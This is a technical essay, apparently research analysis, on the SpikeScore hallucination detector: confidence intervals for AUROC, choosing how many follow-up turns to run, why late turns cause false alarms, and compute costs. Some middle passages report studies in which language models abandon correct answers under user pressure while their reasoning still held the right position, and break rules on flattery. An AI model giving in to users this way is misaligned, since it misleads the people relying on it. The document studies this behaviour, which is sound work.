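Suppose a test set has 500 hallucinated and 500 correct answers, and the measured AUROC is A = 0.78. A standard approximation to its standard error, with n answers in each class, is

SE = √(A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)) / n

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the chance that two random hallucinated answers both score higher than one correct answer. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the chance that one hallucinated answer scores higher than two correct ones. The standard error is about 0.015, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.81. Most of the SpikeScore test sets contain 1,000 answers, so their precision should be similar if about half the answers were hallucinated. The SVAMP test set has only about 300, which would raise the standard error to about 0.027.

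The same formula, adapted to classes of different sizes, gives standard errors for the future-context results. True-False has about 2,000 sentences in each class, so the standard error for one model is about 0.006, and a gap of 0.019 is probably real. SC-ChatGPT has only 491 hallucinated sentences, and its standard error of about 0.014 is larger than the 0.008 advantage of drawing more samples.

For two windows cut from the same dialogues, these separate standard errors overstate the uncertainty in the difference between them. If a test set contains unusually hard questions, AUROC will be low at both 15 and 20 turns, and the difference will hardly change. When the two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their difference is SE × √(2(1 − ρ)). This is about 0.021 for separate test sets, where ρ is 0, and about 0.005 if ρ is 0.95, an assumed but plausible value for neighboring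 windows.

A paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without assuming a correlation. The operator randomly draws 500 hallucinated and 500 correct answers from the test set, with replacement, then calculates AUROC at both window lengths on that same sample and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. The same repetitions can give an interval for specificity if the operator resets the threshold in each one. With 500 correct answers and a specificity near 0.6, the standard error is at least 0.02, so the specificity curve will be rougher than the AUROC curve.

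The operator should draw whole dialogues, never individual turns, because the turns of a dialogue depend on each other. If several questions concern the same passage, as can happen in CoQA, the operator should draw passages and keep each passage's questions together. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* similarly resamples whole families of related runs.

Pairing helps little when few scores change between the two conditions. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on long factual answers, comparing each model's scores in single-turn and multi-turn settings. Factual accuracy was lower in the multi-turn setting for 12 models, significantly so for 9. The hallucination score rose or stayed level for 11, but the rise was significant for only 3. The researchers attributed this to hallucinations being too rare for many pairs to differ. SpikeScore has a similar problem on its plateau,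 because any answer whose largest swing comes before turn 15 has the same score at turns 15 and 20 unless a bigger swing follows. The comparison therefore depends on the few answers whose scores do change.

The following invented results show how to choose. The last column compares each window with 20 turns, which has the highest AUROC.

| K | AUROC | Specificity at 80% sensitivity | Difference in AUROC from K = 20 (95% interval) |
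|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.46 | −0.082 (−0.108 to −0.056) |
| 10 | 0.755 | 0.55 | −0.027 (−0.043 to −0.011) |
| 15 | 0.778 | 0.60 | −0.004 (−0.013 to +0.005) |
| 20 | 0.782 | 0.60 | – |
| 30 | 0.781 | 0.58 | −0.001 (−0.012 to +0.010) |
| 50 | 0.772 | 0.53 | −0.010 (−0.028 to +0.008) |

Before looking at the results, the operator decides how much AUROC to give up for a shorter window. The right choice is then the shortest window for which the whole interval for the loss in AUROC lies within that tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.02, that window is 15 turns, because at 10 turns the loss could be as large as 0.043. It would be a mistake to choose the shortest window that isn't significantly worse than the best, because a small test set gives wide intervals, and that rule would then favor short windows only because the data were poor.

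At 50 turns, the interval for the change in AUROC includes zero, so this test alone wouldn't establish a decline. But specificity has fallen from 0.60 to 0.53, and if a paired interval confirmed that drop, it would matter more to an operator who needs to catch 80% of false answers. If the end of the curve matters, running the same dialogues further may be worthwhile. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* found an apparent dip of 0.143 in the share of loops that stayed where an inserted text had pushed them. After another 50 steps of the same runs, the dip had shrunk to 0.039, with an interval that included zero.

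Resampling the answers doesn't capture the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Over six random draws of prompts, Deng and colleagues found that AUROC ranged from 0.729 to 0.742 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the range for Qwen3-8B was nearly twice as wide. Two windows cut from the same dialogue share their early prompts, so only part of this variation cancels when they are compared. An operator choosing between 15 and 20 turns should therefore repeat the comparison with at least two or three draws.

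The highest AUROC among many windows also tends to overstate how well that window performs, because chance has usually raised the top score. To avoid this bias, an operator can choose K and its threshold on one set of questions, then measure accuracy once on a second set that wasn't used to train the probe either. If the detector will handle unfamiliar subjects, the second set should come from a different dataset. With six datasets, an operator could choose K on five, test it on the sixth and repeat until each had been left out once. If the chosen K stayed between 15 and 20 every time, the operator would have much better reason to use a value in that range on a seventh dataset.

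## Why late turns raise false alarms on correct answers

Deng and colleagues attribute the decline in AUROC toward turn 50 to late drift. They suggest that even a conversation that began with a correct answer may occasionally drift until the model hallucinates. The rest of the conversation then often contains the same kind of spikes as one that began with a false answer, so the detector flags the correct answer and specificity falls.

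They inferred this from the AUROC curves rather than measuring it. They do not report specificity at different window lengths or how many correct conversations contain a false reply by a given turn. All six of their case dialogues begin with false answers, and the one correct dialogue they plot for comparison stays consistent apart from minor self-corrections. They did measure the average SpikeScore of correct answers, but only over 20 turns, before the decline begins.

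The way SpikeScore works partly explains the late false alarms. SpikeScore is a running maximum, so AUROC can drop only if new, larger swings raise the scores of some correct answers above those of hallucinated ones. AUROC equals specificity averaged over every level of sensitivity, so a drop means that specificity has fallen on average, though not necessarily at the sensitivity an operator cares about.

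The curves can't show why the turn scores of correct conversations swing. The replies may have become false, the follow-up prompts may have pushed the model into revising a good answer, or the probe may have scored true replies incorrectly. Correct conversations may even be no less stable at turn 40 than at turn 5, and the detector may just have had more chances to raise a false alarm.

### A model with two rates

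A general form of the earlier toy calculation shows how much damage extra chances can do by themselves. Let g be the chance per turn of a swing large enough for a flag in a conversation that began with a hallucinated answer, and h the smaller chance in one that began with a correct answer. After K independent turns,

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − g)^K

specificity = (1 − h)^K

The detector's output in this model is only a yes or a no. A hallucinated answer outranks a correct one if it has a flag and the correct one doesn't, and the two tie if both or neither have one. Counting ties as half gives

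AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

The table sets g at 0.15 and varies h.

| h | AUROC at 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns | Best K | AUROC at best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 18 | 0.89 |
| 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 13 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.58 |

Adding turn K + 1 raises AUROC only if the share of hallucinated answers first flagged at that turn, g(1 − g)^K, is greater than the share of correct answers first flagged then, h(1 − h)^K. After 18 turns, only 5% of hallucinated answers are still unflagged. With h at 0.01, turn 19 would flag another 0.80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flag another 0.83% of correct ones, so the best window ends at turn 18.

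In this model, h is constant across turns. AUROC falls because few hallucinated answers are left to catch, while most correct answers can still be flagged by mistake. A late decline is therefore not, by itself, evidence that correct conversations become less stable. If they do, the decline is steeper. For example, raising h from 0.01 to 0.03 after turn 20 would make AUROC at 50 turns 0.66 instead of 0.80.

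Even with a constant h of 0.01, the model's AUROC falls by 0.09 between 20 and 50 turns, which is more than the "mild" decline that Deng and colleagues describe. A likely reason is that real answers differ in how prone they are to large swings. Suppose that one correct answer in five has a 5% chance of a large swing at each turn and the other four have no chance of one. The average chance at the start is still 1%, but the vulnerable answers are soon flagged and few new false alarms follow. AUROC now peaks at 0.92 at 25 turns and is still 0.91 at 50. One would therefore expect a long plateau with a slight dip at the end if false alarms were concentrated in a minority of correct answers.

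### How often correct positions fail

The real value of h for SpikeScore is unknown, but other studies have followed correct or acceptable replies through longer conversations. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models hold a correct position against a user who keeps disagreeing. It used 100 questions, each resting on a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. A second language model played the user for up to 25 turns, and a third judged each reply. The judge recorded a collapse only if the tested model asserted the false assumption as a general truth in its own voice. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

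| Model | No correct position at turn 1 | Collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 15 | By turn 20 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

The collapse figures include conversations in which the model never stated the correct position, so they slightly overstate how many correct positions collapsed. GPT-5.6 Terra began with the correct position in 98 of the 100 conversations, and 63 of those collapsed.

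These rates are much too high to use as h, because the simulated user never concedes and must make a new argument every turn, whereas SpikeScore's prompts never argue for a false answer. Failure also depends on the subject. When the user instead argued for a stereotype about a group of people, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed in none of 100 conversations by turn 5 and in 20 by turn 25.

The number of failures keeps growing as conversations get longer, but the surviving conversations do not become more fragile. Among GPT-5.6 Terra conversations that had not yet collapsed, the chance of collapse averaged 6.5% per turn over turns 2 to 5, 2.2% over turns 16 to 20, and 3.6% over turns 21 to 25. For Claude Sonnet 5, it fell from 12% per turn over turns 2 to 5 to about 1.5% over the last ten turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro was weakest over turns 6 to 10, then also became steadier. The positions that were easiest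 to overturn collapse first, much as in the model with one vulnerable answer in five.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, ran a similar test with a much gentler user. They studied social conduct, such as whether a chatbot flatters people or claims to have human feelings. In one experiment, they continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges each, using a small language model without access to the rules under test to write the user's messages. They checked each new reply against every rule that the original message might lead a model to break, which gave 1,125 conversation-rule pairs.

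If the first reply had kept the rule, the model broke it 25.6% of the time at turn 2, rising to 31.5% at turn 4. If the first reply had already broken it, the rate stayed near 68% throughout. These rates correspond to h and g, although they concern conduct instead of factual errors and come from older models. They also let one check the effect of a longer window. Suppose a detector had to guess whether the first reply broke the rule by looking only at later replies:

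| Replies observed | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 only | 69.1% | 74.4% | 0.72 |
| Any violation in turns 2 to 4 | 82.4% | 54.1% | 0.68 |

Observing two more turns catches more of the hallucinated first replies but wrongly flags so many correct ones that AUROC falls. The two-rate model produces this pattern when h is high, and here the same pattern appears in measured data.

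The same experiment shows that violations are not independent across turns. If they were, a violation rate of 25.6% or more per turn would produce at least one violation in about 59% of the initially clean cases. Huang and colleagues found at least one in only 45.9%, because violations clustered in some conversations.

Neither study shows that factual errors in general become more common in later turns. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model wrote two natural follow-up questions for each conversation. Outside programming, the researchers asked the models for citations and counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source did not exist or did not support it. The hallucination rate rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming.

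Errors may increase in later turns because models build on their own earlier mistakes. In conversations about research questions, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply appeared again later, depending on the model. Programming conversations tend to move from a broad request to build something to a narrow one, such as fixing a single function, which leaves the model less room to make things up. Whether errors increase therefore depends on what the later messages ask for as well as on the length of the conversation.

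The rise in the other subjects is weak evidence about correct answers, since the rates pool all conversations and most of them had problems from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 without web search, for example, hallucinated 84% of its claims about research. But the study suggests a problem for induced continuations. Fan and colleagues counted errors in answers to new questions, and some of SpikeScore's prompts also ask for new material, such as edge cases, hidden connections or alternative theories. A model could stay consistent with a correct answer for 30 turns and then make a false claim about a side issue. If the probe's score jumped at that point, the detector would flag the original answer because of an unrelated mistake.

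*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that drift can level off. The study measured how far three open-weight models' next-word probabilities diverged from GPT-4.1's at each turn, given the same conversation. In one task, the models repeatedly rewrote text under increasingly contradictory instructions, and in another they played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated but stayed within a limited range.

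To describe this, they related the change in divergence from one turn to the next to its current level D:

change = a + bD + noise

If b is negative, a high divergence tends to fall again, and it settles around −a/b, where the expected change is zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated level is 20.4. It fell to 17.6 when the user's goal was restated at turns 4 and 7.

The conversations were short, only 8 turns in the rewriting task, and divergence from GPT-4.1 is not the same as factual error, since a model can repeat GPT-4.1's mistakes or give a correct answer in different words. Even if the finding carries over, a detector that uses the maximum score across turns would still raise false alarms. Drift that levels off corresponds to a constant h, the chance of a false alarm at each turn, and an h of 0.03 produces a false alarm on 78% of correct answers by turn 50.

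The effect of reminders may be more useful, since restating the original question every few turns might keep a conversation that began with a correct answer from wandering. But it might also stabilize conversations that began with false answers, and the detector relies on those being unstable. Dongre and colleagues did not test hallucination detection, so an operator would have to measure both effects.

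### Separating the possible causes

SpikeScore's prompts become more forceful over the early turns, and Deng and colleagues describe the stronger ones as "revision-seeking". The strongest reflective prompt tells the model to state what it would revise in its previous answer, which implies that something needs revising. A model that follows instructions well might therefore find fault with a correct answer. Starting with weak prompts only delays these forced revisions.

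In one experiment, researchers told the model never to contradict the user. After reading the conversations, they concluded that the more aggressive follow-ups appeared to override that instruction, which suggests that forceful prompts matter. *SPINE* offers a cleaner comparison because the number of turns is the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of conversations when the simulated user adapted its arguments, but in 20% when the user's messages came from a fixed script. Both figures include conversations that were wrong from the start, so the difference in lost correct positions is proportionally larger.

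Tang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning where it was available. In the false-assumption conversations, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 83% of the collapses they examined, depending on the model. In many collapses, then, the model gave in to the user rather than forgetting the right answer during a long conversation.

Strong prompts are a less clear explanation for the decline near turn 50. Deng and colleagues describe the escalation only for the early turns, and some late messages in their case dialogues are among the mildest in the library. The message at turn 10 of the cookie conversation was "Great! Continue.", and the model corrected its cactus answer at turn 17 after a simple request to reflect. If prompts stop getting stronger well before turn 20, they can't explain a much later decline unless their effects build up.

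The probe may also cause false alarms, since it is trained only on first answers. Constant and steadily growing errors cancel out in SpikeScore, so only erratic probe errors would have this effect. If each turn score has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the second-order difference S(k+1) − 2S(k) + S(k−1) has variance σ² + 4σ² + σ² = 6σ², and so a standard deviation of about 2.4σ.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the noise follows a bell curve and the true score is constant. The chance that noise alone pushes the score to the threshold at a given turn is less than 0.01% when σ is 0.05 and about 4% when σ is 0.10. If long contexts doubled the probe's noise, the detector could therefore go from raising almost no false alarms to raising at least one on most correct answers over 30 turns, even if every reply were true.

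Four tests could help tell these causes apart.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Late drift | Check every reply in correct conversations against the reference answer | Replies become false when the scores swing |
| Stronger prompts | Run separate dialogues at a constant prompt strength of 1, 3 or 5 | False alarms increase with strength at the same turn number |
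| Probe error | Score the same true replies after short and long conversations | Scores vary more after long conversations |
| More chances | Compare the largest swing in turns 1–20 with the largest in turns 31–50 | The two are about equal in size |

The last test takes the least work because it needs only the stored scores. Both stretches contain 18 second-order differences, so if the late stretch has larger swings, the reason can't be that it had more chances to produce them.

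Testing the effect of prompt strength requires new dialogues. Each group should have the same questions and the same mix of prompt types, since a critical prompt and an encouraging one may have different effects even at equal strength. Another group could start with the strongest prompts and end with the weakest. If the false alarms moved to the early turns, the likely cause would be the prompts. If they stayed in the late turns, it would be the length of the conversation. The operator also has to include answers that began false, because weak prompts might reduce false alarms but leave so many hallucinations undisturbed that AUROC gets worse.

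Checking the late replies is most important because it shows whether the text really changed or only the score did. GPT-4o already labels the first answers, so it could label the later ones too. A reply that no longer mentions the original answer would need a separate label, since it neither repeats nor retracts that answer. If most late score swings occurred while the replies stayed true, the operator should try to fix the probe first, for example by adding labeled late replies to its training data. Another useful check would be to repeat the 50-turn study with perplexity, which needs no training on first answers. A similar decline would make the probe's training a less likely cause, though perplexity may also behave differently in long contexts.

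These causes can also work together. A strong prompt may lead the model to make a false statement, which later replies repeat. Both the check of the replies and the test of prompt strength would then be positive, and milder prompts would be the natural remedy.

### Limiting late false alarms

The simplest correction is to recalibrate the threshold for each K. The operator takes a set of answers known to be correct, calculates their SpikeScores at that window length and sets the threshold so that 90% of them fall below it. On similar questions, this keeps specificity near 90% whether the window is 10 turns or 50. But the threshold rises as the window gets longer, so the detector misses hallucinated answers whose swings are only moderate. Recalibration also doesn't improve AUROC, and the false alarms return if correct answers on a new subject swing more than those in the calibration set.

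The detector could also discount late turns, for example by multiplying each second-order difference by 0.95 for every turn after the tenth. A swing at turn 17 would then keep 70% of its size, and one at turn 40 only 21%. A large late reversal could still count, but small fluctuations would not get the same weight. However, the discount also shrinks genuine evidence, such as the correction to the cactus answer at turn 17. The operator also has to tune both the rate and the turn at which the discount begins, and these would be easy to overfit with a small calibration set.

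Requiring two large swings looks very attractive in the two-rate model. With g at 0.15 and h at 0.01, it changes the results as follows:

| Turns | Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One swing | 96% | 82% | 0.89 |
| 20 | Two swings | 82% | 98% | 0.90 |
| 50 | One swing | 100% | 61% | 0.80 |
| 50 | Two swings | 100% | 91% | 0.95 |

The best window also grows from 18 turns to 37, so the gain requires about twice as many replies. The rule also has to count separate episodes, because a single odd reply can produce several large differences. If the turn scores are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the absolute second-order differences are 0.6, 1.2 and 0.6, all above a threshold of 0.5.

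Most of the gain from requiring two swings depends on false alarms being independent. If one correct answer in five is vulnerable and the rest are safe, as in the earlier example, a vulnerable answer that swings once will probably swing again. Requiring two swings then raises specificity at 50 turns only from 82% to 86%. The rule would help even less with late drift as Deng and colleagues describe it, because they expect the spikes to continue after the first slip. It would also miss a hallucinated answer that the model reverses only once.

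A capped window is cruder, but it removes late false alarms whatever their cause, and its length doesn't have to be exactly right. In the two-rate model, an operator who assumed that h was 0.01 would stop at 18 turns. If h were really 0.03, the best window would be 13 turns, but stopping at 18 would lower AUROC by less than 0.02. The cap misses hallucinations that come to light only later, but it is the safest choice until the operator knows why late scores swing, and it is the only one of these remedies that also saves compute.

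## Counting the compute and choosing a fixed number of turns

The compute saved by a shorter window depends on how long the dialogue is and how the operator runs it. In the least efficient setup, turns 11 to 20 require about three times as much reading as the first ten turns, while in an efficient setup they use only slightly more compute than the first ten.

### What each turn adds

At every follow-up turn, the model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply, which the probe then scores. Suppose the question and the answer being judged total 250 tokens, each follow-up prompt is 15 tokens, and each reply is 200. At turn 2, the model reads 265 tokens and writes 200. At turn 3, it reads 480, because the conversation now includes the first follow-up reply and a second prompt. By turn 20, it reads 4,135 tokens and still writes 200.

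Over a window of K turns, the totals are

tokens written = 200(K − 1)

tokens read = 265(K − 1) + 215(K − 1)(K − 2) / 2

The last term comes from earlier follow-ups that the model reads again at each turn, and it grows with the square of K.

| K | Tokens written | Tokens read if the model starts afresh each turn | New prompt tokens | Final length of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 800 | 2,350 | 60 | 1,110 |
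| 10 | 1,800 | 10,125 | 135 | 2,185 |
| 20 | 3,800 | 41,800 | 285 | 4,335 |
| 50 | 9,800 | 265,825 | 735 | 10,785 |

Going from 10 turns to 20 roughly doubles the text the models generate but quadruples the text they process. In Tang and colleagues' test of models under pressure, the tested model and the simulated user each had to process the whole history at every turn, and the budget for model calls limited each set of questions to 100.

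Most of this reading is avoidable. For every token it reads or writes, a language model computes intermediate numbers that it uses to process later tokens through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. These numbers depend only on the text up to that point, so they stay valid as the conversation grows. With prefix reuse, the software that runs the model stores them instead of recomputing them. The model then reads only the 15 tokens of the new prompt at each turn, or 285 tokens over 20 turns instead of 41,800. If the software has already discarded the numbers for the original question and answer, it has to process those 250 tokens once more.

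Prefix reuse works only if the earlier text stays exactly the same. SpikeScore meets this condition because it only adds follow-ups to the end of the conversation. A system that put the current time at the top of each request, or replaced old turns with a summary, would lose the stored numbers from the change onward. Some chat software also removes a model's written reasoning from earlier turns, so the model has to process the shortened replies again.

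Attention work and memory use still grow with the conversation's length. Each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones, so the total work of attention increases roughly with the square of the length. At these lengths, attention is a small part of the total computation. For a model like Llama-3.1-8B, attending to 4,335 earlier tokens adds about 15% to the arithmetic for a new token. Llama-3.1-8B also needs about 128 kilobytes of memory to store the numbers for one token at the usual precision, or 0.57 gigabytes for a 20-turn conversation. Running 100 such conversations at once would take 57 gigabytes, most of the memory of a large graphics processor. Commercial providers also tend to charge a reduced rate for stored text, so the bill still includes a small quadratic term.

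The model already computes the activations that the probe uses. If the software saves them, scoring only requires running a very small network. If it doesn't, the operator can pass the finished conversation through the model once, which can double the number of tokens processed. One pass over 4,335 tokens gives the activations for all 20 turns, because later text doesn't affect earlier activations. Repeating the pass after every turn without prefix reuse would require processing 45,850 tokens.

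Reply length can matter more than any of this. Deng and colleagues ran the two Qwen3 models in a mode that encourages deliberation before answering. If deliberation added 1,000 tokens to each reply, a 20-turn window would require generating 22,800 tokens instead of 3,800.

The replies also have to come one after another. At 50 tokens per second, the follow-ups in the example take 36 seconds for a 10-turn window and 76 seconds for a 20-turn one. The operator can run many dialogues in parallel, but that doesn't help a user waiting for one answer. Induced continuations are therefore better suited to checking answers after the fact, or to cases where a one-minute delay is acceptable.

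### What a measured overhead looks like

Deng and colleagues cite compute as a reason to limit the window but give no token counts or running times for SpikeScore. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) gives some figures for a different kind of detector, which generates no follow-up turns. It checks the replies of a chatbot for Indian consumer law. For each reply, it retrieves twice as many legal documents as the chatbot used and summarizes the earlier conversation. A language model then lists the suspected errors, grades their severity and drops the minor ones.

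The chatbot processed an average of 27,538 tokens per conversation in 11 model calls, while the detector processed 69,402 in 23 calls, or 2.52 times as many tokens. Running both therefore takes about 3.5 times as many tokens as running the chatbot alone. The paper also gives running times of 551 and 1,388 seconds per conversation, but these are the token counts divided by an assumed 50 tokens per second. Models process input much faster than they generate output, so the true times are probably far shorter.

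Anaokar and colleagues state that token use grows roughly linearly with conversation length. They don't plot this, but it is plausible for the conversations they studied, which contained only about 1,283 tokens of dialogue over seven turns. The average chatbot call processed about 2,500 tokens, so most of them must have been instructions and legal documents, which add a similar number at every turn. But the chatbot and the summarizer also process the whole history each time. At the same rate of dialogue, the history alone would exceed 2,500 tokens after 15 turns, and a linear estimate of token use would then be too low.

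The conversations averaged 7.39 turns, so HalluDetect's 69,402 tokens come to roughly 9,400 per turn. In the earlier example, a 20-turn continuation takes 45,600 tokens for one answer if the model reprocesses the whole conversation at each turn, and 4,085 with prefix reuse. The continuation therefore processes either about five times as many tokens as HalluDetect or less than half as many, depending on whether prefix reuse is turned on in the serving software. The comparison is rough because these totals count tokens read and tokens written equally, although writing a token is slower and usually more expensive.

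### Whether to buy any turns at all

Before choosing between 10 and 20 turns, an operator should check whether a detector that needs no extra turns would do as well. The strongest such detector in the SpikeScore experiments is *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Each layer of a model updates the internal representation of every token, using both attention to earlier text and knowledge stored in the layer. For each token, ICR Probe compares the direction of the update with the pattern of attention. A close match suggests that the layer mostly moved information around, and a poor match suggests that it added stored knowledge. The method averages this measure over the answer's tokens to get one number per layer, then trains a network on these numbers. The network has fewer than 16,000 parameters, compared with about 110,000 for SAPLMA's.

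The following table gives the average AUROC of each detector in the cross-dataset SpikeScore experiments.

| Model | SAPLMA on the first answer | ICR Probe on the first answer | SpikeScore over 20 turns | SpikeScore minus ICR Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.569 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.576 | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.571 | 0.738 | 0.747 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.579 | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.044 |

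Compared with SAPLMA, the continuation takes the same kind of probe from little better than chance to a useful detector, but ICR Probe achieves most of that improvement without generating any extra tokens. For the two smaller gains, an operator would have to generate 19 replies per answer for almost no improvement. ICR Probe also has the higher AUROC in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and training dataset, three of them with Llama-3.2-3B.

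The case for continuing the dialogue is stronger when the model answers using retrieved documents. Deng and colleagues trained the detectors on CoQA and tested them on TriviaQA and RAGTruth, giving the model four retrieved passages with each question. SpikeScore beat ICR Probe by about 0.02 on both datasets for Llama-3.2-3B and by 0.08 to 0.10 for the two Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-8B, the gain was about 0.09, compared with only 0.009 in the main experiments, so the value of continuing can vary greatly with the setting even for the same model.

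SAPLMA's poor results may also exaggerate how badly single-answer probes transfer. When Zhang and colleagues moved detectors between four datasets, SAPLMA's AUROC fell by 10.2% on average and ICR Probe's by 8.6%. Those four datasets all contain factual or reading questions, whereas Deng and colleagues also moved probes between trivia, multiple-choice questions and mathematics. An operator whose new questions resemble the old ones may lose much less accuracy than the table suggests.

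A newer method weakens the case further. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, take the model's activations at the end of the question and at the end of the answer, and subtract from the second whatever points in the same direction as the first. They expect the remainder to depend less on the subject of the question. They trained the detector on three general question sets and tested it on biomedical questions, where its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.78 for four models, compared with 0.55 to 0.64 for SAPLMA. With Qwen3-14B, detection took 0.0126 seconds per question, about 2% of the 0.64 seconds needed to generate the answer. If each follow-up reply took as long as the original answer, 19 would take about 12 seconds, nearly a thousand times as long as detection. Yao and colleagues did not test SpikeScore or ICR Probe, so we don't know which of the three is most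 accurate.

Their results also suggest labeling answers from the target subject as an alternative to generating continuations. A version of their detector trained on biomedical questions reached 0.81 to 0.86 on the same subject, which is 0.08 to 0.09 higher than the best detector without such training. That gain is about twice SpikeScore's largest average lead over ICR Probe. Labeling a few thousand answers is done once, while a continuation has to be generated for every answer scored. I expect labels to be the better choice for a system that handles one stable subject, and continuations to make more sense when the subjects keep changing or nobody can label the answers.

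All these detectors need access to a model's internal activations, so none of them works on a model available only through a provider's interface. SpikeScore can use perplexity instead if the provider reveals token probabilities.

### Putting errors and compute on one scale

We can't tell from AUROC whether a gain of 0.04 is worth 19 replies, because AUROC and compute are measured in different units. Researchers in early classification of time series have studied this kind of problem for about two decades. They want to classify a sequence of measurements, such as a patient's vital signs, before all of it has arrived. Waiting improves the classification, but the delay has its own downside.

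Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020), in *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms*, credit a 2015 paper by Dachraoui and colleagues with first treating this as the minimization of a single loss. The loss adds the expected cost of a wrong classification to the cost of the delay so far, with both in the same unit, such as dollars. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, recommend the average of this loss over a set of labeled examples as the best criterion for both training and evaluating a method:

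average cost = (1/M) × the sum over M examples of (cost of the classification + cost of the delay)

With a fixed window, the delay is K turns for every example. A correct classification costs nothing, so only misses and false alarms contribute to the first part. The average cost of a window of K turns therefore becomes

L(K) = base rate × cost of a miss × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm × false-alarm rate + compute per turn × K

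The miss rate is 1 minus sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. Since turn 1 already exists, multiplying by K − 1 instead of K is also reasonable, but it lowers every window's loss by the same amount and leaves the best K unchanged. Treating compute per turn as constant is a good approximation with prefix reuse. Without prefix reuse, the last term should use the full compute from the token formulas.

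Researchers often replace this loss with a simpler formula, such as the harmonic mean of accuracy and earliness, which Renault and colleagues call a proxy. A proxy has its own built-in trade-off between errors and delay, which may not suit the application. They also note that researchers commonly give every error the same penalty and increase the penalty for delay linearly, although in many applications some errors are worse than others or the harm from delay grows very quickly. For hallucinations, a false medical dose should count for more than a misdated film, and if a user is waiting, the second minute may be much worse than the first.

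The loss can be used to work out how much compute SpikeScore's lead over ICR Probe justifies. Suppose 10% of answers are hallucinated, the detector must catch 80% of them, and a false alarm adds 1 unit of loss. If the scores of hallucinated and correct answers follow bell curves of equal width, raising AUROC from 0.744 to 0.786, as with Llama-3.1-8B, raises specificity from about 0.53 to 0.61. This reduces the loss by 0.9 × 0.076, or about 0.07 units per answer. The 19 extra turns are therefore worthwhile only if the compute for each adds less than about 0.4% of the loss from a false alarm. With Llama-3.2-3B, each turn would have to add less than 0.01%, even assuming that the lead of 0.001 is real.

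### A worked example

The two-rate model from the previous section shows how the best K depends on the losses. Suppose the chance per turn of a large swing is g = 0.15 after a hallucinated answer and h = 0.01 after a correct one. A miss adds 10 units of loss and a false alarm adds 1. Each column gives the average loss per answer.

| Turns observed | 10% base rate, free compute | 10% base rate, 0.01 per turn | 1% base rate, free compute | 1% base rate, 0.01 per turn |
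|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.100 | **0.100** |
| 3 | 0.641 | 0.671 | **0.091** | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.283 | 0.383 | 0.114 | 0.214 |
| 14 | 0.221 | **0.361** | 0.140 | 0.280 |
| 19 | **0.202** | 0.392 | 0.177 | 0.367 |
| 50 | 0.356 | 0.856 | 0.391 | 0.891 |

At a 10% base rate, the best window is 19 turns if compute isn't counted and 14 if each turn adds 0.01 to the loss. At a 1% base rate, the best window is 3 turns even when compute isn't counted, and the loss is only 9% lower than with no testing. If each turn adds 0.01 to the loss at this base rate, the operator does best not to test at all.

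The reason is that turns are worth less when there is less to find. At a 1% base rate, the third turn reduces the expected cost of misses by 0.0108 and raises that of false alarms by 0.0097. The fourth reduces the first by only 0.0092 and raises the second by 0.0096. In general, if compute is free, the best K is the ratio

ln(R) / ln((1 − h) / (1 − g)), rounded up,

where R is (base rate × cost of a miss × g) / ((1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm × h). If R is less than 1, no testing is best.

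Because R enters only through its logarithm, rough estimates of the penalties are good enough. Doubling the penalty for a miss to 20 moves the best window at a 10% base rate from 19 turns to 23. The loss also changes little near its minimum, staying within about 0.015 of it for any window between 15 and 25 turns. A tenfold error in the base rate matters more, as the table shows.

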